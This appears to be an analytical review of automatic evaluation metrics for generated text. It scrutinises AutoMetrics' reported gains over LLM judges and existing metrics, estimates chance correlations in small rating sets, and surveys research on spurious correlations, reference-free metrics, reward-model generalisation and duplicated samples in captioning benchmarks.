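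Winata and colleagues got good results with MetaMetrics on established tasks. They tested it on news summaries that people had rated for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The XGBoost version reached an average τ of 0.210, compared with 0.140 for BLEURT, the best single older metric, and 0.151 for a plain average of the metrics. When they added metrics based on newer language models, the best combination reached 0.447. Most of that came from G-Eval, which uses GPT-4 as the judge and scored 0.422 on its own.

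On question answering, XGBoost reached 0.536, compared with 0.494 for the best single metric. On translation, it only tied with the strongest existing metric, at an average correlation of 0.825, and a simple weighted average did slightly better than both.

Ryan and colleagues took the metrics from this work and fitted XGBoost to their own training data.

### Results on the test data

These are the values of τ that Ryan and colleagues report, with the three new tasks on the left:

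| Method | Co-Gym | RealHumanEval | EvalGen | HelpSteer2 | SimpEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best existing metric | 0.074 ± 0.00 | 0.138 ± 0.00 | 0.193 ± 0.00 | 0.327 ± 0.00 | 0.246 ± 0.00 |
| MetaMetrics | −0.119 ± 0.02 | 0.025 ± 0.01 | −0.214 ± 0.01 | 0.204 ± 0.00 | 0.127 ± 0.01 |
| Fine-tuned model | 0.223 ± 0.20 | 0.049 ± 0.06 | 0.054 ± 0.05 | 0.039 ± 0.03 | 0.076 ± 0.08 |
| *With GPT-4o-mini* | | | | | |
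| LLM judge | 0.199 ± 0.13 | 0.069 ± 0.01 | 0.161 ± 0.14 | 0.259 ± 0.01 | 0.272 ± 0.02 |
| DnA-Eval | 0.185 ± 0.10 | 0.152 ± 0.01 | 0.174 ± 0.16 | 0.255 ± 0.02 | 0.234 ± 0.03 |
| AutoMetrics | −0.034 ± 0.17 | 0.160 ± 0.00 | 0.334 ± 0.06 | 0.324 ± 0.01 | 0.321 ± 0.04 |
| *With Qwen3-32B* | | | | | |
| LLM judge | 0.276 ± 0.19 | 0.025 ± 0.01 | 0.272 ± 0.13 | 0.334 ± 0.02 | 0.294 ± 0.04 |
| DnA-Eval | 0.353 ± 0.25 | 0.071 ± 0.15 | 0.232 ± 0.19 | 0.260 ± 0.02 | 0.042 ± 0.04 |
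| AutoMetrics | 0.365 ± 0.08 | 0.145 ± 0.00 | 0.382 ± 0.05 | 0.342 ± 0.01 | 0.316 ± 0.02 |

With Qwen3-32B, AutoMetrics beat all five competitors on every dataset. On product descriptions and travel plans, it probably used only generated metrics, because the default settings exclude MetricBank for datasets that small. The selection counts fit this, since the regression picked each of two reward models exactly ten times, once for every run on chatbot answers and code suggestions. Generated metrics therefore seem to have beaten a single existing metric by 0.382 to 0.193 on product descriptions and by 0.365 to 0.074 on travel plans.

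This still isn't a clean comparison of generated and existing metrics, because AutoMetrics combined up to five metrics and its competitor was a single metric. The test results don't include a run that applied the same regression to existing metrics alone. In a separate experiment on the amount of training data, Ryan and colleagues compared generated metrics with the mixed pool on test data, but again didn't test existing metrics on their own.

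Much of the advantage over existing metrics may come simply from using an LLM judge. With Qwen3-32B, a plain judge with no generated criteria beat the best existing metric on four of the five datasets. On travel plans, τ rose from 0.074 for the existing metric to 0.276 for the plain judge, and AutoMetrics added another 0.089. The exception was code suggestions, where the existing metric scored 0.138 and the plain judge scored 0.025.

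DnA-Eval, which generates criteria without using ratings, beat the best existing metric on two of the five datasets with either model. With Qwen3-32B, it did worse than the plain judge on three of the five, including product descriptions, so asking about three specific qualities instead of one general one doesn't reliably help.

AutoMetrics beat the plain judge by the most where the judge had the least guidance. With Qwen3-32B, the gain was 0.022 for simplified sentences and 0.008 for chatbot answers, the two tasks with detailed instructions. It was 0.110 for product descriptions and 0.120 for code suggestions, where the judge had only a one-line question. A better prompt might close some of that gap. But the two tasks with detailed instructions are also the familiar ones, so the prompts may not be the reason the gains differed.

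MetaMetrics did far worse here than in its developers' own tests. Its τ on product descriptions was −0.214, so reversing its ranking would have predicted the ratings better. Winata and colleagues tested it on tasks that many of the metrics were designed for, and with much more data. For one of their image-captioning datasets, they trained it on 30% of the 5,882 rated pairs, or about 1,765. Here, XGBoost was trained on 57 product descriptions and 37 travel plans.

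The failure isn't good evidence against existing metrics as a group. On the development data for the same two tasks, the regression in AutoMetrics scored 0.389 and 0.258 using only existing metrics. The failure is probably due at least as much to XGBoost and the particular choice of metrics as to existing metrics in general.

### The failure on travel plans

With GPT-4o-mini, AutoMetrics scored −0.034 on travel plans, so its 17 generated metrics ranked the plans no better than chance. The plain judge scored 0.199 with the same model, and the best existing metric also beat AutoMetrics.

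When Ryan and colleagues tested the four default formats separately on travel plans in the development data, GPT-4o-mini's metrics reached τ values between 0.45 and 0.51, and Qwen3-32B's reached 0.43 to 0.56. But on the test data, the complete method scored −0.034 with one model and 0.365 with the other. Ryan and colleagues don't explain the difference. The method may have overfit to the 37 training plans, or the set of test plans may have been unlucky.

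They nevertheless describe AutoMetrics as consistently the best option for any dataset and either model. American Express likewise says that it "consistently outperforms strong baselines". Neither statement fits the result on travel plans. AutoMetrics with GPT-4o-mini also scored 0.003 below the best existing metric on chatbot answers.

Ryan and colleagues found that metrics work less well when the model applying them is not the one that produced them, and they advise developers to rerun the whole procedure when they change models. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-32B are small models from 2024 and 2025, so these scores are a poor guide to how well a current model would do.

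### Deliberately damaged outputs

Ryan and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't depend on users' ratings. They had a language model make some outputs worse on purpose and rewrite others without changing their quality. A good metric should lower its score for the first group and keep it about the same for the second. They measured

sensitivity = share of damaged outputs that score lower than the original

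stability = 1 − average absolute change in score after a harmless rewrite

On simplified sentences, chatbot answers and travel plans, AutoMetrics scored the damaged version lower in 81.0% to 97.8% of cases, depending on the dataset. The best existing metric tended to be stable, but the methods based on LLM judges performed especially well overall. Stability is of little use without sensitivity, since a metric that gives every text the same score has a perfect stability of 1.

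A colleague from outside the project checked the method by rating 150 simplified sentences, 90 of them damaged. The colleague's ratings had a sensitivity of 0.83, meaning that about one in six damaged sentences didn't look worse to the colleague.

This test probably favours LLM judges, because a language model planned the damage and another call to a language model looked for it. Spotting deliberate damage is also easier than predicting which of two undamaged travel plans a user will prefer.

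### The 33.4% gain

The abstract of Ryan and colleagues' paper promises an improvement of up to 33.4% over LLM judges. They attribute the figure to product descriptions, but their own results give a different number:

(0.382 − 0.272) / 0.272 ≈ 40%

The figure isn't the largest gain either. With Qwen3-32B, the gain over the plain judge was 7% for simplified sentences, 2% for chatbot answers, 32% for travel plans and 480% for code suggestions. The last percentage is huge only because the plain judge scored just 0.025. Someone may have confused a percentage with a correlation, since AutoMetrics' τ on product descriptions with GPT-4o-mini was 0.334.

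A second claim is that AutoMetrics beats every competitor by more than the 95% interval on all datasets except HelpSteer2 and Co-Gym. But with Qwen3-32B, the intervals for AutoMetrics and the plain judge also overlap on simplified sentences (0.296 to 0.336 for AutoMetrics, 0.254 to 0.334 for the judge) and product descriptions (0.332 to 0.432 for AutoMetrics, 0.142 to 0.402 for the judge).

### How much could be chance

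Even intervals that don't overlap would leave out an important source of error, which is how much the result would change with different travel plans. Ryan and colleagues calculated the intervals from five runs, which only shows how much the result changes when the language model writes different criteria or gives different scores. The best existing metric has an interval of ±0.00 on every dataset because it gives the same outputs the same scores in every run.

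A rough estimate of the missing error is possible. If a metric is unrelated to the ratings and there are no ties, the standard error of τ on n outputs is

SE = √(2(2n + 5) / (9n(n − 1)))

Ryan and colleagues don't say how they split the 35 travel plans not used for training into development and test sets. If all 35 were test plans, the standard error would be √(150/10,710), or about 0.12, and a useless metric would score between −0.23 and 0.23 in 95% of samples. If only 18 were test plans, the range would be −0.34 to 0.34. Only two of the nine test results for travel plans lie outside that wider range, 0.353 for DnA-Eval and 0.365 for AutoMetrics, both with Qwen3-32B. Ties in the ratings would widen the range slightly.

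The same formula gives a margin for the gaps between generated and existing metrics on the development data. If the errors of the two pools are unrelated, the margin for a difference is √2 times the margin for one result. The table assumes the largest development set that each dataset could supply:

| Dataset | Generated minus existing | Development outputs, at most | 95% margin for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
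| SimpEval | +0.038 | 360 | ±0.10 |
| HelpSteer2 | −0.068 | 20,324 | ±0.01 |
| EvalGen | +0.114 | 43 | ±0.29 |
| RealHumanEval | −0.023 | 5,204 | ±0.03 |
| Co-Gym | +0.175 | 35 | ±0.33 |

The real development sets were smaller, so the margins of error should be wider. But both pools scored the same outputs, so some of their errors will cancel out, which makes the margins narrower. The gap on travel plans would be convincing only if a lot of the errors cancelled out.

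The two large wins for generated metrics have some further support. AutoMetrics also beat the best existing metric on the test portions of EvalGen and Co-Gym, which contain different outputs. It did so with both language models on product descriptions, but only with Qwen3-32B on travel plans.

HelpSteer2 is the only dataset where the gap clearly exceeds the margin, and it would do so even with just 1,000 development answers, for which the margin is about ±0.06. Existing metrics won there, but one of the reward models may have been trained on some of the answers it later scored, including answers that Ryan and colleagues kept out of their own training data. Its developers trained it on version 0.2 of a collection of preferences called Skywork, and Winata and colleagues, who used version 0.1, list HelpSteer2 among the collection's sources. A team with a new task won't find a reward model already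 trained on its users' ratings.

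## Why can an existing metric stop tracking preference on a new task?

Collecting more ratings would shrink these margins of error but wouldn't improve the metrics. With 10,000 rated travel plans, the team would have a very precise estimate of the weak relationship between toxicity scores and user satisfaction. The problem is harder to spot when a metric agrees well with people on one task but not on the next. *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation* (Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto, 2022) formally explains how this happens.

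### Agreement through a third feature

Let F(x, y) be a metric's score for an output y written in response to an input x, and let H(x, y) be the human judgment of it. S(x, y) is a simple feature such as length. Researchers check the metric on one set of data, p_eval, where S goes with quality. On another, carefully constructed set, p_test, it doesn't. The metric is spuriously correlated with S if

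1. F and H correlate strongly under p_eval but not under p_test, and
2. F still correlates with S under p_test.

Suppose half the replies in a dialogue dataset come from professional writers and the other half are ungrammatical nonsense. A grammar checker's scores would match human preferences almost perfectly. On a dataset where every reply is grammatical but some don't answer the question, its scores wouldn't help predict which replies people prefer.

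The same thing can happen with length. In this invented example, a reward model's score depends heavily on the number of words:

| Output | Words | Metric score | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat answer A | 30 | 0.25 | 2 |
| Chat answer B | 80 | 0.45 | 1 |
| Chat answer C | 150 | 0.60 | 3 |
| Chat answer D | 220 | 0.80 | 4 |
| Chat answer E | 300 | 0.75 | 5 |
| Product description V | 40 | 0.30 | 4 |
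| Product description W | 70 | 0.40 | 5 |
| Product description X | 110 | 0.55 | 3 |
| Product description Y | 160 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Product description Z | 210 | 0.70 | 2 |

Among the chat answers, the metric orders eight of the ten pairs as people do, so τ = (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. Among the product descriptions, it orders only three of the ten as people do, so τ = (3 − 7)/10 = −0.4. The metric favors longer text equally on both tasks, with a τ of 0.8 between its scores and the word counts. But people like long chat answers, which leave less out, and dislike long product descriptions.

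With enough ratings, a regression could make this metric useful by giving it a negative weight, but only because the relationship between length and quality reversed. If length were unrelated to quality on the new task, the part of the score that depends on length would be noise, and no weight would make it predictive.

### Word overlap, perplexity and length

Durmus and colleagues looked for this problem in metrics that researchers were using. They started with the faithfulness of news summaries, meaning whether the article supports everything in the summary. They compared FactCC and DAE, trained metrics that score faithfulness without a reference summary, with two crude measures of copying. Coverage is the percentage of the summary's words that also occur in the article, and density is the average length of the passages that the summary copies. Summaries that copy a lot tend to be faithful,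 but the amount of copying can't distinguish a faithful summary from an unfaithful one that copies just as much.

On summaries from 16 systems, density agreed with human ratings about as well as DAE did, and significantly better than FactCC. Both trained metrics also correlated more strongly with density than with people. The correlations were 0.59 and 0.36 for FactCC, and 0.76 and 0.38 for DAE. (These are Spearman correlations, which also compare rank orders.)

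For dialogue, the simple features were length and perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. Neither takes any account of what the other speaker said. These are some of the correlations that Durmus and colleagues report for three trained metrics:

| Metric | Dialogue dataset | With people | With perplexity | With length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USL-H | PersonaChat | 0.496 | 0.092 | 0.506 |
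| USL-H | TopicalChat | 0.318 | 0.037 | 0.359 |
| MAUDE | PersonaChat | 0.303 | 0.373 | −0.089 |
| DialogRPT | DailyDialog | 0.025 | −0.182 | 0.359 |

On TopicalChat, a simple combination of perplexity and length predicted human ratings significantly better than any of the three trained metrics. DialogRPT was trained on replies and upvotes from the discussion site Reddit, so it resembles an early reward model, but its scores on everyday conversations were nearly unrelated to what people liked.

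These correlations probably make the problem look somewhat worse than it is. Human ratings are noisy, whereas length and density are measured exactly, so even a good metric could correlate more closely with length or density than with the ratings. A correlation with either feature also doesn't prove that the metric relies on it.

A second experiment gives better evidence. Durmus and colleagues picked out the systems that people rated as highly faithful even though they copied little, because the best systems of the time were of this kind. They then checked how often each metric ranked two systems in the same order as people:

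| Metric | All pairs of systems | Pairs of faithful systems that copy little |
|---|---|---|
| Density | 81.0% | 40.5% |
| FactCC | 78.9% | 38.3% |
| DAE | 80.4% | 37.9% |
| FactCC retrained on a newer model | 77.9% | 27.7% |
| The same, trained to ignore density | 85.3% | 59.2% |

Within the second group, both trained metrics did worse than guessing, as density did. Systems of similar quality are harder to rank, but that alone wouldn't push the results below 50%. The group contains only some of the 16 systems, though, so there are few pairs to compare.

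For the last row, the researchers added a second part to the model, trained it to predict density from the model's internal representation, and trained the rest of the model to make that prediction fail. The last two rows differ only in this addition, so reliance on copying probably caused much of the failure. Even so, 59.2% isn't a very good result.

### Metrics that need no reference

A team with a new task usually has to rely on metrics that work without references, and these have a further weakness. A text generator scores possible outputs y for an input x and returns the best one it can find. A reference-free metric M also scores y given x. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, therefore argue that such a metric is itself a text generator, whose ideal output is

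ŷ = the y that maximises M(x, y)

They searched for these ideal outputs with three metrics. Prism-src scores a translation by its average log-probability under a translation model, so they could have that model translate the text. The German sentence "er hat nur einen mächtigen Kater" means he has quite a hangover, but *Kater* can also mean "tomcat". The model's translation, which said he has "only one powerful cat", scored −0.4, higher than the correct human translation's −1.6.

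Researchers generated several good candidate translations and kept the one that scored highest on COMET-QE, another translation metric. From German to English, the chosen translations scored 38% higher on COMET-QE than the best entry in a 2019 competition. For QuestEval, a summary metric, they built a summary by repeatedly adding the sentence from the article that raised the score most. The optimised outputs were often average or worse on reference-based metrics.

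Deutsch and colleagues then treated each optimised output as a human reference and scored the competing systems by their similarity to it. These similarity scores correlated with the metrics' own scores at 0.95 for Prism-src, 0.92 for COMET-QE and 0.88 for QuestEval. Scoring a system without a reference was therefore roughly the same as comparing it with a reference written by the metric's own model. If a system writes something better than that model would, the metric can give it a lower score for being different. In German-to-English translation, all but one of the competing systems got a higher Prism-src score than the human translation.

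The evidence is limited because nobody rated the optimised outputs, so their poor quality is inferred from other metrics' scores. Deutsch and colleagues also cite a 2021 study by Agrawal and colleagues that found no sign that Prism-src ranked systems similar to its own model too highly. The bias against human translations was weaker in COMET-QE, which was trained on human ratings. Reward models are also trained on people's choices, so they may be less biased than Prism-src.

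Deutsch and colleagues' objection to existing reference-free metrics also applies to generated criteria, so it isn't a reason to prefer generated criteria. A judge that rates the realism of a travel plan, for example, sees only the request and the plan, and it might give higher scores to plans like those its own model would write.

### Many metrics, little new information

Using several metrics is a precaution against one failing. Colombo, Peyrard and colleagues (2022), in *The Glass Ceiling of Automatic Evaluation in Natural Language Generation*, tested how much this helps on nine datasets from summarisation, translation, dialogue and image description. They measured d, the share of system pairs that two metrics rank in opposite orders. Kendall's τ equals 1 − 2d.

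| Comparison | Average d | τ |
|---|---|---|
| Two automatic metrics | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Two human criteria, such as readability and content | 0.16 | 0.68 |
| An automatic metric and a human criterion | 0.35 | 0.30 |

The metrics agreed with one another twice as closely as with human judgments. Newer metrics such as BERTScore ranked systems in much the same order as BLEU and ROUGE did.

A formula for ordinary correlations gives a rough idea of the consequences. If each of k metrics has a correlation r with the ratings, and any two of them have a correlation ρ with each other, the average of their standardised scores has a correlation with the ratings of

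R = r × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ))

Suppose each metric correlates with human preference at r = 0.30 and with every other metric at ρ = 0.60, using values of τ as stand-ins for both. Five metrics combined would then correlate with preference at 0.36, and adding more such metrics could not raise that above 0.30/√0.60, or about 0.39. If the five metrics were uncorrelated with one another, they would reach 0.67.

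Colombo and colleagues got a similar result in practice. They trained XGBoost to predict each human criterion from all the automatic metrics combined, and τ on held-out data rarely exceeded 0.4. The other human criteria predicted each criterion much better, and adding the automatic metrics to them barely helped. They suggest that good systems tend to be good at everything, which would explain why human ratings of supposedly separate qualities correlate.

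Their pool consisted mostly of word-overlap and embedding metrics, so the ceiling may not apply to a pool that includes reward models or LLM judges. In the MetaMetrics experiments described above, adding metrics based on newer language models more than doubled τ on news summaries. Adding a different kind of metric helps a developer more than adding another variant of ROUGE.

### Ratings from another domain

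Training a metric on human ratings can get it past word overlap, but the metric may depend on where the ratings came from. Translation metrics such as COMET are trained on ratings from WMT, an annual competition in which domains such as news recur. WMT's organisers wrote in 2022 that these metrics were robust to different domains.

Zouhar, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains*, tested fine-tuned metrics on biomedical abstracts. They collected about 25,000 expert judgments covering 11 language pairs. Values of τ from two datasets aren't directly comparable, so they measured each metric's lead over the average of three simple ones, including BLEU. The fine-tuned metrics had a much smaller lead on biomedical text than on the competition's own data, and sometimes none. BERTScore and Prism, which use language models but don't learn from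 ratings, showed no such loss. The comparison assumes that the simple metrics work equally well in both domains.

When Zouhar and colleagues added biomedical ratings to COMET's training data, its correlation with human judgment (τ) rose from 0.287 to 0.313 with 1,000 ratings and to 0.328 with 6,000. Training the underlying language model on more biomedical text, without ratings, improved BERTScore but not COMET. So COMET's weakness came from the ratings it had learned from, not from unfamiliar vocabulary.

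COMET lost much of its advantage on biomedical text but was still the best metric there in absolute terms. Metrics that prompt a large language model also had a much smaller lead on this text, and outsiders can't tell why because the models' training data are secret.

A metric's accuracy can also shift with changes smaller than a new domain. In *Contextual Metric Meta-Evaluation by Measuring Local Metric Accuracy*, Deviyani and Diaz (2025) deliberately damaged outputs and counted how often each metric scored the original higher. For translation, the metrics' accuracy and ranking both changed depending on which system had written the text. For speech recognition, accuracy varied between speakers, but the ranking was more stable. Like Ryan and colleagues' test with damaged outputs, this test provides only indirect evidence about what people would choose.

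### Reward models on unfamiliar writing

Reward models have shown similar losses in recent tests. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on one preference dataset and tested them on others of the same broad kind, such as a different set of helpfulness comparisons. They first trained a small model on human choices, then used it to label data for a larger one.

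In one case, the larger model beat the small one by 1.48 percentage points on the original collection, but by only 0.52 points on another. Le and colleagues developed a training method to reduce the problem, but even with it, one model that had improved on its own collection scored 2.61 points below its small teacher on another. Using labels from a weak model may make these failures more common than using only human labels would.

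Creative writing is a harder test because a reward model can't rely on spotting mistakes. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 1,800 pairs of English and Chinese texts in eight genres. They removed texts with serious errors and pairs with large differences in length, and trained annotators scored the rest for creativity and style. On average, ordinary reward models picked the better text 52.7% of the time and LLM judges without special training picked it 53.9% of the time, so removing error and length cues hurt both kinds of evaluator.

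Ying and colleagues describe both averages as indistinguishable from chance, but individual models did better. One ordinary reward model scored 62.6% on the 1,200 English pairs, nearly nine standard errors above chance. The average may also contain a mistake, because two different reward models have identical English results in seven of the eight genres.

The abstract contrasts these averages with 81.8% for generative reward models, which write out their reasoning before they choose, but that figure is the single best result, from one model on English. The average across three such models and both languages is about 65%. Ying and colleagues show that ordinary reward models are much weaker once factual errors are removed. This doesn't prove that the models rely on spurious cues, since people have good reason to dislike factual errors.

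Reward models also make many errors on other recent tests. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) gives each request four responses in different styles, because users may want different things from the same task. The best of 24 reward models chose correctly in 49.27% of cases, compared with 25% for random choice. In *RM-OPD* (2026), a generative reward model trained on three specialised domains was about 52% accurate at picking the best of several responses in creative and professional writing. On pairs of creative texts it reached 65%, while a more conventional training method reached 68%.

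Ratings from the right domain help here, as they did for COMET. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) trained reward models on preferences between stories, and they beat untrained LLM judges, the best of which were right about 70% of the time. But one version of the training data has 395,000 pairs, so a team with 37 rated travel plans can't train a reward model this way.

### Duplicates in the captioning benchmarks

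A trained metric that does well on a different dataset may have been trained on some of the same samples and ratings. In November 2026, Zhang, Li and colleagues audited metrics for image captions in *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?*. Three recent collections of human ratings, Polaris, Nebula and Spica, share many images and captions. By comparing pixels and text, the researchers found that 68.4% of the rated samples in Polaris's test set were also in Spica's training set, nearly always with the same ratings.

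Retraining a metric called Pearl without the duplicates lowered its τ on the Polaris test set from 0.613 to 0.576. Training with the duplicates had raised τ by 0.064 on the duplicated samples, but by only 0.012 on samples whose images were not in the training data. The gain on duplicated samples also grew with each pass through the training data, as one would expect from memorisation. Removing a similar amount of other data instead of the duplicates did not eliminate the gain.

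For another metric, DENEB, the duplicates added less than 0.01. Its training set stored each duplicated caption once, while Pearl's repeated it about six times. Zhang and colleagues don't dispute each metric's originally published results, because the test sets behind them hardly overlap with the metric's own training set. The problem comes when later researchers compare metrics across collections. Reward models may have a similar problem with the chatbot answers in HelpSteer2.

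The audit also found that a high τ can come mostly from an easy part of the task. About a quarter of the Polaris test samples have the lowest possible rating, usually because the caption has little to do with the image. For the variant of τ that these researchers use, the total splits exactly into two parts:

τ = w₁ × (2 × AUC − 1) + w₂ × τ among the other captions

AUC is the probability that the metric scores a randomly chosen better caption above a randomly chosen lowest-rated one. On Polaris, the AUC term has a weight of about 0.45, and τ among the better captions has a weight of about 0.55. Recent metrics have an AUC of about 0.96, which contributes 0.45 × (2 × 0.96 − 1), or roughly 0.41. If a metric also had a τ of 0.31 among the better captions, about what Zhang and colleagues found when they used other people's ratings in place of a metric, that would add only 0.17. About 70% of the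 total would therefore come from rejecting obviously bad captions, but a developer choosing between two decent captions needs a metric that ranks the better ones correctly.

Zhang and colleagues then ranked 33 metrics without the duplicates. Pearl came 12th on Polaris, but would have come first if the duplicates had been included. A ridge regression on the outputs of ready-made image and text models matched or beat Pearl, DENEB and a third trained metric on all three recent test sets. LLM judges that could also see the image came first on these sets without any training on the ratings. On three older benchmarks, a judge trained on human ratings came first.

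The winning judges on Polaris and Spica were also given reference captions, and the judges' developers don't document which images were in the training data. Captioning isn't a new task for the other metrics either. The audit supports using a judge rather than a trained metric, but it didn't test criteria written for a particular task.

### Where older metrics did well

A small trained metric can beat a much larger LLM judge on the task it was built for. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, tested CometKiwi, a translation metric from 2022, on pairs of translations that were hard to tell apart. CometKiwi chose the better translation 86% of the time from English into Chinese, compared with 80% for GPT-4o. But from Chinese into English, it chose correctly 59% of the time, compared with 77% for GPT-4o.

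Gehrmann also compared evaluators on whether an article supports its summary. A metric trained on ratings from the same dataset, which has over 100,000 of them, had a correlation of 0.59 with human ratings, while the best LLM judge reached 0.50. The judges beat a general model for checking whether one text follows from another, which reached 0.43, so Gehrmann suggests they could be useful where no such training data exist.

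A simple metric can also do well on a task it wasn't made for. *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation* (Moramarco, Papadopoulos Korfiatis and colleagues, 2022) studied programs that write a doctor's notes from the transcript of a consultation. Five clinicians listened to 57 mock consultations and corrected five notes for each, four by a program and one by the doctor. The researchers recorded the editing time and counted the errors, then compared both with the scores from 18 automatic metrics.

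One of the best metrics was Levenshtein distance, the number of single characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. It doesn't account for meaning, so changing "no fever" to "fever" counts as only three edits, although the two are medically opposite. With the doctor's own note as the reference, Levenshtein distance had a correlation of 0.547 with editing time, compared with 0.497 for BERTScore and 0.384 for ROUGE-L. ROUGE-L did worse than just counting the sentences in a note, which had a correlation of 0.413.

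Moramarco and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for why edit distance suited their study, even though nobody had designed it for clinical notes. They measured editing time, which records how much work it takes to correct a note, and edit distance measures something similar. Editing time isn't quite the same as preference, though, since a clinician might prefer a note that needs more typing but has no dangerous mistakes.

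The result also depends on the reference. The correlation for Levenshtein distance rises to 0.780 when the reference is the clinician's corrected version, but that is close to measuring the edits themselves. Using the doctor's own note as the reference probably makes every metric look better than it is, because that note was also one of the five under evaluation and matches itself perfectly. When scores were averaged over three references, BERTScore correlated better than Levenshtein distance with the total number of errors and omissions (0.710 to 0.650). A clinic that already has doctors' notes can try both metrics with little effort, but the travel team can't use either because it has no reference plans.

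## When does adding existing metrics make the prediction worse?

On the development data, the pool that mixed existing and generated metrics scored 0.104 below generated metrics alone on travel plans and 0.029 below on product descriptions. A regression should be able to avoid this loss by giving a weight of zero to any metric that doesn't help, such as toxicity if it is unrelated to how users rate travel plans.

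These tasks have the smallest training sets, with 37 and 57 ratings. Ryan and colleagues hypothesize that existing metrics tend to be "noisy predictors" on new tasks, and that with so few ratings, some of them correlate with the ratings by chance. The regression can't distinguish these correlations from real ones, so it gives those metrics weight. Ryan and colleagues suspect that generated metrics are less noisy, and that more ratings would help the regression filter out the useless metrics. They don't calculate how large chance correlations should be, though this is easy to do.

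### How large a chance correlation gets

Suppose a metric's scores are unrelated to the ratings and there are no ties. Put the n outputs in order from the lowest rating to the highest. For each output, count how many of the outputs before it have a higher metric score. These are the discordant pairs. For the output in position i, the count is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to i − 1, whatever the earlier counts were, so its variance is (i² − 1)/12. Adding these variances for all n outputs gives the variance of D, the total number of discordant pairs:

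var(D) = n(n − 1)(2n + 5) / 72

There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs in all, so τ = 1 − 4D/(n(n − 1)). The variance of τ is therefore the variance of D times 16/(n²(n − 1)²), which simplifies to

var(τ) = 2(2n + 5) / (9n(n − 1))

The square root is the same standard error used to calculate the margins for the test results. It is about 0.115 for 37 ratings, so a useless metric will often have a τ of 0.1 or −0.1 on the travel team's training data.

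With 37 ratings, a useless metric can easily look as good as a useful one. The team has 19 existing metrics that work without references. If all 19 were unrelated to the ratings and to one another, the largest τ among them would average about 0.21, or 1.84 standard deviations above zero. Existing metrics can also keep negative weights, so a strong negative correlation matters just as much, and the strongest τ in either direction would average about 0.25. For comparison, AutoMetrics with Qwen3-32B scored between 0.145 and 0.382 on the five test sets.

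Testing each metric for significance wouldn't solve this. At the usual threshold of 0.05, at least one of 19 unrelated metrics would pass about 62% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁹).

### What chance does to the weights

AutoMetrics's regression weights each metric in proportion to its Pearson correlation (not τ) with the training ratings. With n training ratings, an unrelated metric has an average squared correlation of 1/(n − 1), so the squared weights of 19 unrelated metrics add up to about 19/(n − 1) before the regression rescales them.

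Now suppose the pool also contains five useful metrics that are uncorrelated with each other, and each has a true correlation of 0.3 with the ratings. Their total squared weight is 5 × 0.3² = 0.45. With 37 ratings, the total for the 19 useless metrics is 0.53, so they have more influence on the combined score than the useful ones.

The effect on new outputs follows from the formula for the correlation of a weighted sum. If ρ_j is the true correlation of metric j with the ratings, and the metrics don't overlap, the combined score has a correlation with new ratings of

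R = (w₁ρ₁ + w₂ρ₂ + … + w_dρ_d) / √(w₁² + w₂² + … + w_d²)

Adding an unrelated metric increases the denominator of this fraction without changing the numerator. If the useful metrics get exactly the right weights, R is about 0.45/√(0.45 + 19/(n − 1)).

| Training ratings | Standard deviation of τ for an unrelated metric | Average largest τ among 19 | Total squared weight of the 19 | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
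| 37 | 0.115 | 0.21 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| 57 | 0.091 | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.51 |
| 80 | 0.076 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.54 |
| 640 | 0.026 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.65 |

Without the 19 useless metrics, R would be 0.67. They therefore do a lot of damage with 37 ratings and almost none with 640.

AutoMetrics then keeps only the five metrics with the strongest correlations. This removes most of the useless metrics, but the ones that remain are those whose correlations were strongest by chance. In the same example, useless metrics would take roughly two of the five places if there were 37 ratings, about one if there were 80, and about none if there were 640.

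All of this assumes that the 19 metrics are independent, which they aren't. MetricBank has two toxicity detectors, for example, and three general reward models. When metrics overlap, there are fewer separate chances for a lucky result. If the 19 metrics behaved like eight independent ones, the average largest τ with 37 ratings would fall from 0.21 to 0.16. But overlap doesn't reduce the average total squared weight, which is 19/(n − 1) either way. Overlap also makes errors add up in the combined score, because two toxicity detectors will tend to have the same chance correlation.

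Some of the 19 metrics probably carry information about the ratings. On the development data, existing metrics alone reached a τ of 0.258 on travel plans and 0.389 on product descriptions.

The calculation applies equally to generated metrics, because a useless generated criterion is as likely to correlate by chance as a useless toxicity score. So the hypothesis works only if generated metrics have higher true correlations on average, which has to be shown with evidence.

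### From 5 ratings to 640

Ryan and colleagues tested the effect of the amount of data by training AutoMetrics on 5, 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 ratings from each of three datasets (simplified sentences, chatbot answers and code suggestions). They also trained it on 320 and 640 ratings from the two larger datasets. At each size, they ran several trials with only generated metrics and several with the mixed pool, and measured τ on the full test set.

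On code suggestions, generated metrics alone predicted human preference better than a mixed pool of generated and existing metrics when there were 10 or 20 ratings. On all three datasets, both approaches levelled off at around 80 ratings, and the mixed pool predicted better at that point.

This is roughly what the hypothesis predicts. The existing metrics hurt at first, then help once there are enough ratings to identify the good ones. Ryan and colleagues report an early advantage for generated metrics only on code suggestions, the only new task of the three. Chance correlations are just as large on familiar tasks, but the existing metrics provide more real information there, which offsets the effect of those correlations.

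This evidence is still weak. The results appear only in a plot, without the underlying values, so the size of the early advantage is hard to judge. Scores for code suggestions were low in every experiment, with τ around 0.15, so there wasn't much room for a large gap. For simplified sentences, the mixed pool finished higher, which doesn't match the development data, where the two pools were practically tied (0.275 and 0.276).

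### The 80-rating rule

Based on these results, Ryan and colleagues use only generated metrics by default when there are fewer than 80 training ratings. They reason that most tasks will be new to the existing metrics. The documentation for their code, AutoMetrics' *Automatically generate evaluators that approximate human judgements*, sets the limit at 100 rows, so a team with 90 ratings would also get only generated metrics.

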